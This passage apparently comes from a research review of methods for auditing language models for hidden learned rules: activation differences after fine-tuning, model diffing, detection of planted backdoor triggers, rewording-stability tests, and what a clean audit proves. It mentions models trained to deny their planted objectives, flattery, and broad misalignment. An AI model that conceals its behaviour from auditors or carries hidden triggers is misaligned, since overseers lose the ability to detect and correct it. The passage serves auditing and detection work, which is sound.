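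They tested 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent that received these clues, and could also send five prompts to both versions of a model, identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases. An agent with 50 prompts but no clues did so in 39 percent. This standard was lenient, since an agent could meet it for a model trained on bad medical advice by noticing either the medical subject or the bad advice. The agent with the clues gave a detailed and mostly correct description in only 30 percent of cases, and the agent without them in 1 percent.

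Finding the subject of the training data is also easier than finding the rule a model learned from that data. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine and one that has become broadly misaligned could both produce medical words in this analysis, so the tester would still have to ask about other subjects to tell them apart.

Minder and colleagues think the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. When they replaced this part of the fine-tuned model's activity with the original model's, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose. On ordinary text, the loss fell for two of the three models tested, so the constant representation had been making their predictions worse there.

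The method may work much less well on commercial models. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples substantially weakened the trace, and when there were as many ordinary texts as examples, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the fine-tuning. In one model, the added text also made the intended false facts harder to learn. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

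*Diff Mining* (2026) compares two models' scores for possible next tokens and lists the tokens whose scores changed most across unrelated texts. Another method requires access to the models' parameters and examines how they changed. In some tests, it stopped up to 100 percent of prompts with a planted trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of harmless prompts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers tested this method and the activation method on different kinds of models and measured success differently, so their success rates do not show which is better.

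Comparing models' written answers is enough to find some differences that nobody planted. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used automated comparisons of a preview and a stable release of Google's Gemini and found undocumented changes in style. Tables appeared in 0.7 percent of one version's answers and 13.9 percent of the other's. With some deliberately fine-tuned models, however, the comparison found real side effects of the training but missed the intended behaviour.

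### Why steady answers can still be wrong

A tester can also ask each question in many ways and see what changes. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, did this with eleven models and 96 questions from six datasets. They varied the questions' politeness and length, added irregular spacing and punctuation, and turned questions into instructions. They measured changes in the answer's content, the model's confidence, its internal activity, and how closely the answer copied the question's style. Some of these measurements were impossible for closed models.

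For each question and measure, the instability score is

s = √((1/V) · Σ Δᵥ²)

V is the number of versions, and Δᵥ is the change for version v as a fraction of the measure's full range. If three of four versions produce no change and the fourth produces a change of 0.4, the score is √(0.16/4) = 0.2. The plain average would be 0.1, so the formula gives extra weight to large changes.

| Model | Instability in wording | Instability in meaning |
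|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 |

Gemini's outputs were the most consistent in wording, but GPT-5.4's were the most consistent in meaning. Much of the change in wording may be harmless paraphrase. Omar and colleagues found similar reversals in ranking between other measures and between datasets, and they recommend comparing models by their whole profile of scores.

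The tester can run such a test without suspecting a particular rule, and a large change in the answer's meaning gives them something to investigate. A steady answer is much weaker evidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every wording, such as saying that the ball costs $0.10 in the bat-and-ball problem. Rewording exposes a shortcut only if it changes the cue that the shortcut uses.

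Omar and colleagues chose only changes that preserve a question's meaning, and therefore its right answer. Many conflict tests instead change the meaning, for example by swapping the doctor and the lawyer in "The doctor visited the lawyer." A model that relies on shared words fails such a test because its answer stays the same after the swap.

The number of different questions matters as well, since a random sample of 96 would almost certainly miss a behaviour that appears in one situation in 10,000. Rewording those questions a hundred times hardly helps, because the new versions still describe the same 96 situations. Omar and colleagues say their sample is large enough to measure typical instability but may be too small to detect rare failures.

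### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What the tester needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Internal activity, and many similar models whose rules are known | Rules that none of those models learned |
| Search of the training data | The data, and some idea of what to search for | Rules that no document describes |
| Open-ended questioning | Prompts, and preferably control over how an answer begins | Rare triggers and well-concealed behaviour |
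| Activation differences | Internal activity before and after fine-tuning | Effects of broad training, and rules that were already in the original model |
| Rewording | Prompts | Rules that give the same wrong answer every time |

Developers can use all five methods, while outside testers often have only prompts. An outsider's failure to find anything is therefore weaker evidence than a developer's, even if both spend the same time looking. Testers can also combine methods, as Team 3 did when it used the model's answers to choose search terms for the data.

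### Planted and natural rules

Researchers plant rules in models so that they know the right answer and can count how often an audit finds it. A success shows that a method can detect at least one real change in a model. It doesn't show how often the method would detect a rule that nobody planted, and that rate could be higher or lower than the rate for planted rules.

Planted rules are in some ways easier to find than natural ones. The documents in the auditing game stated the model's objective outright, whereas a natural rule may arise from many texts that never mention it. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves an unusually strong trace. But planted rules can also be harder to find, because researchers often train these models to deny what they do, whereas an accidental habit such as flattery may show in every conversation.

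A natural rule may also have no short description. The Transformers that restored equal counts after some prompts but not others may have followed no rule that a person would think to write down. In a planted test, by contrast, the researchers start with a short description, such as "flatters the user", and check whether the auditor arrives at something similar. The Gemini comparison found natural differences, but no complete list of them exists, so nobody can tell what share it missed.

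This uncertainty affects how much a clean audit should reassure a developer. Suppose one model in five has a harmful unintended rule, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58 percent of such rules, as the best tool did in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the probability of a harmful rule from 20 to about 10 percent. If it finds only 22 percent, as on AuditBench's hardest models, the probability falls only to about 16 percent. The detection rate for natural rules is unknown.
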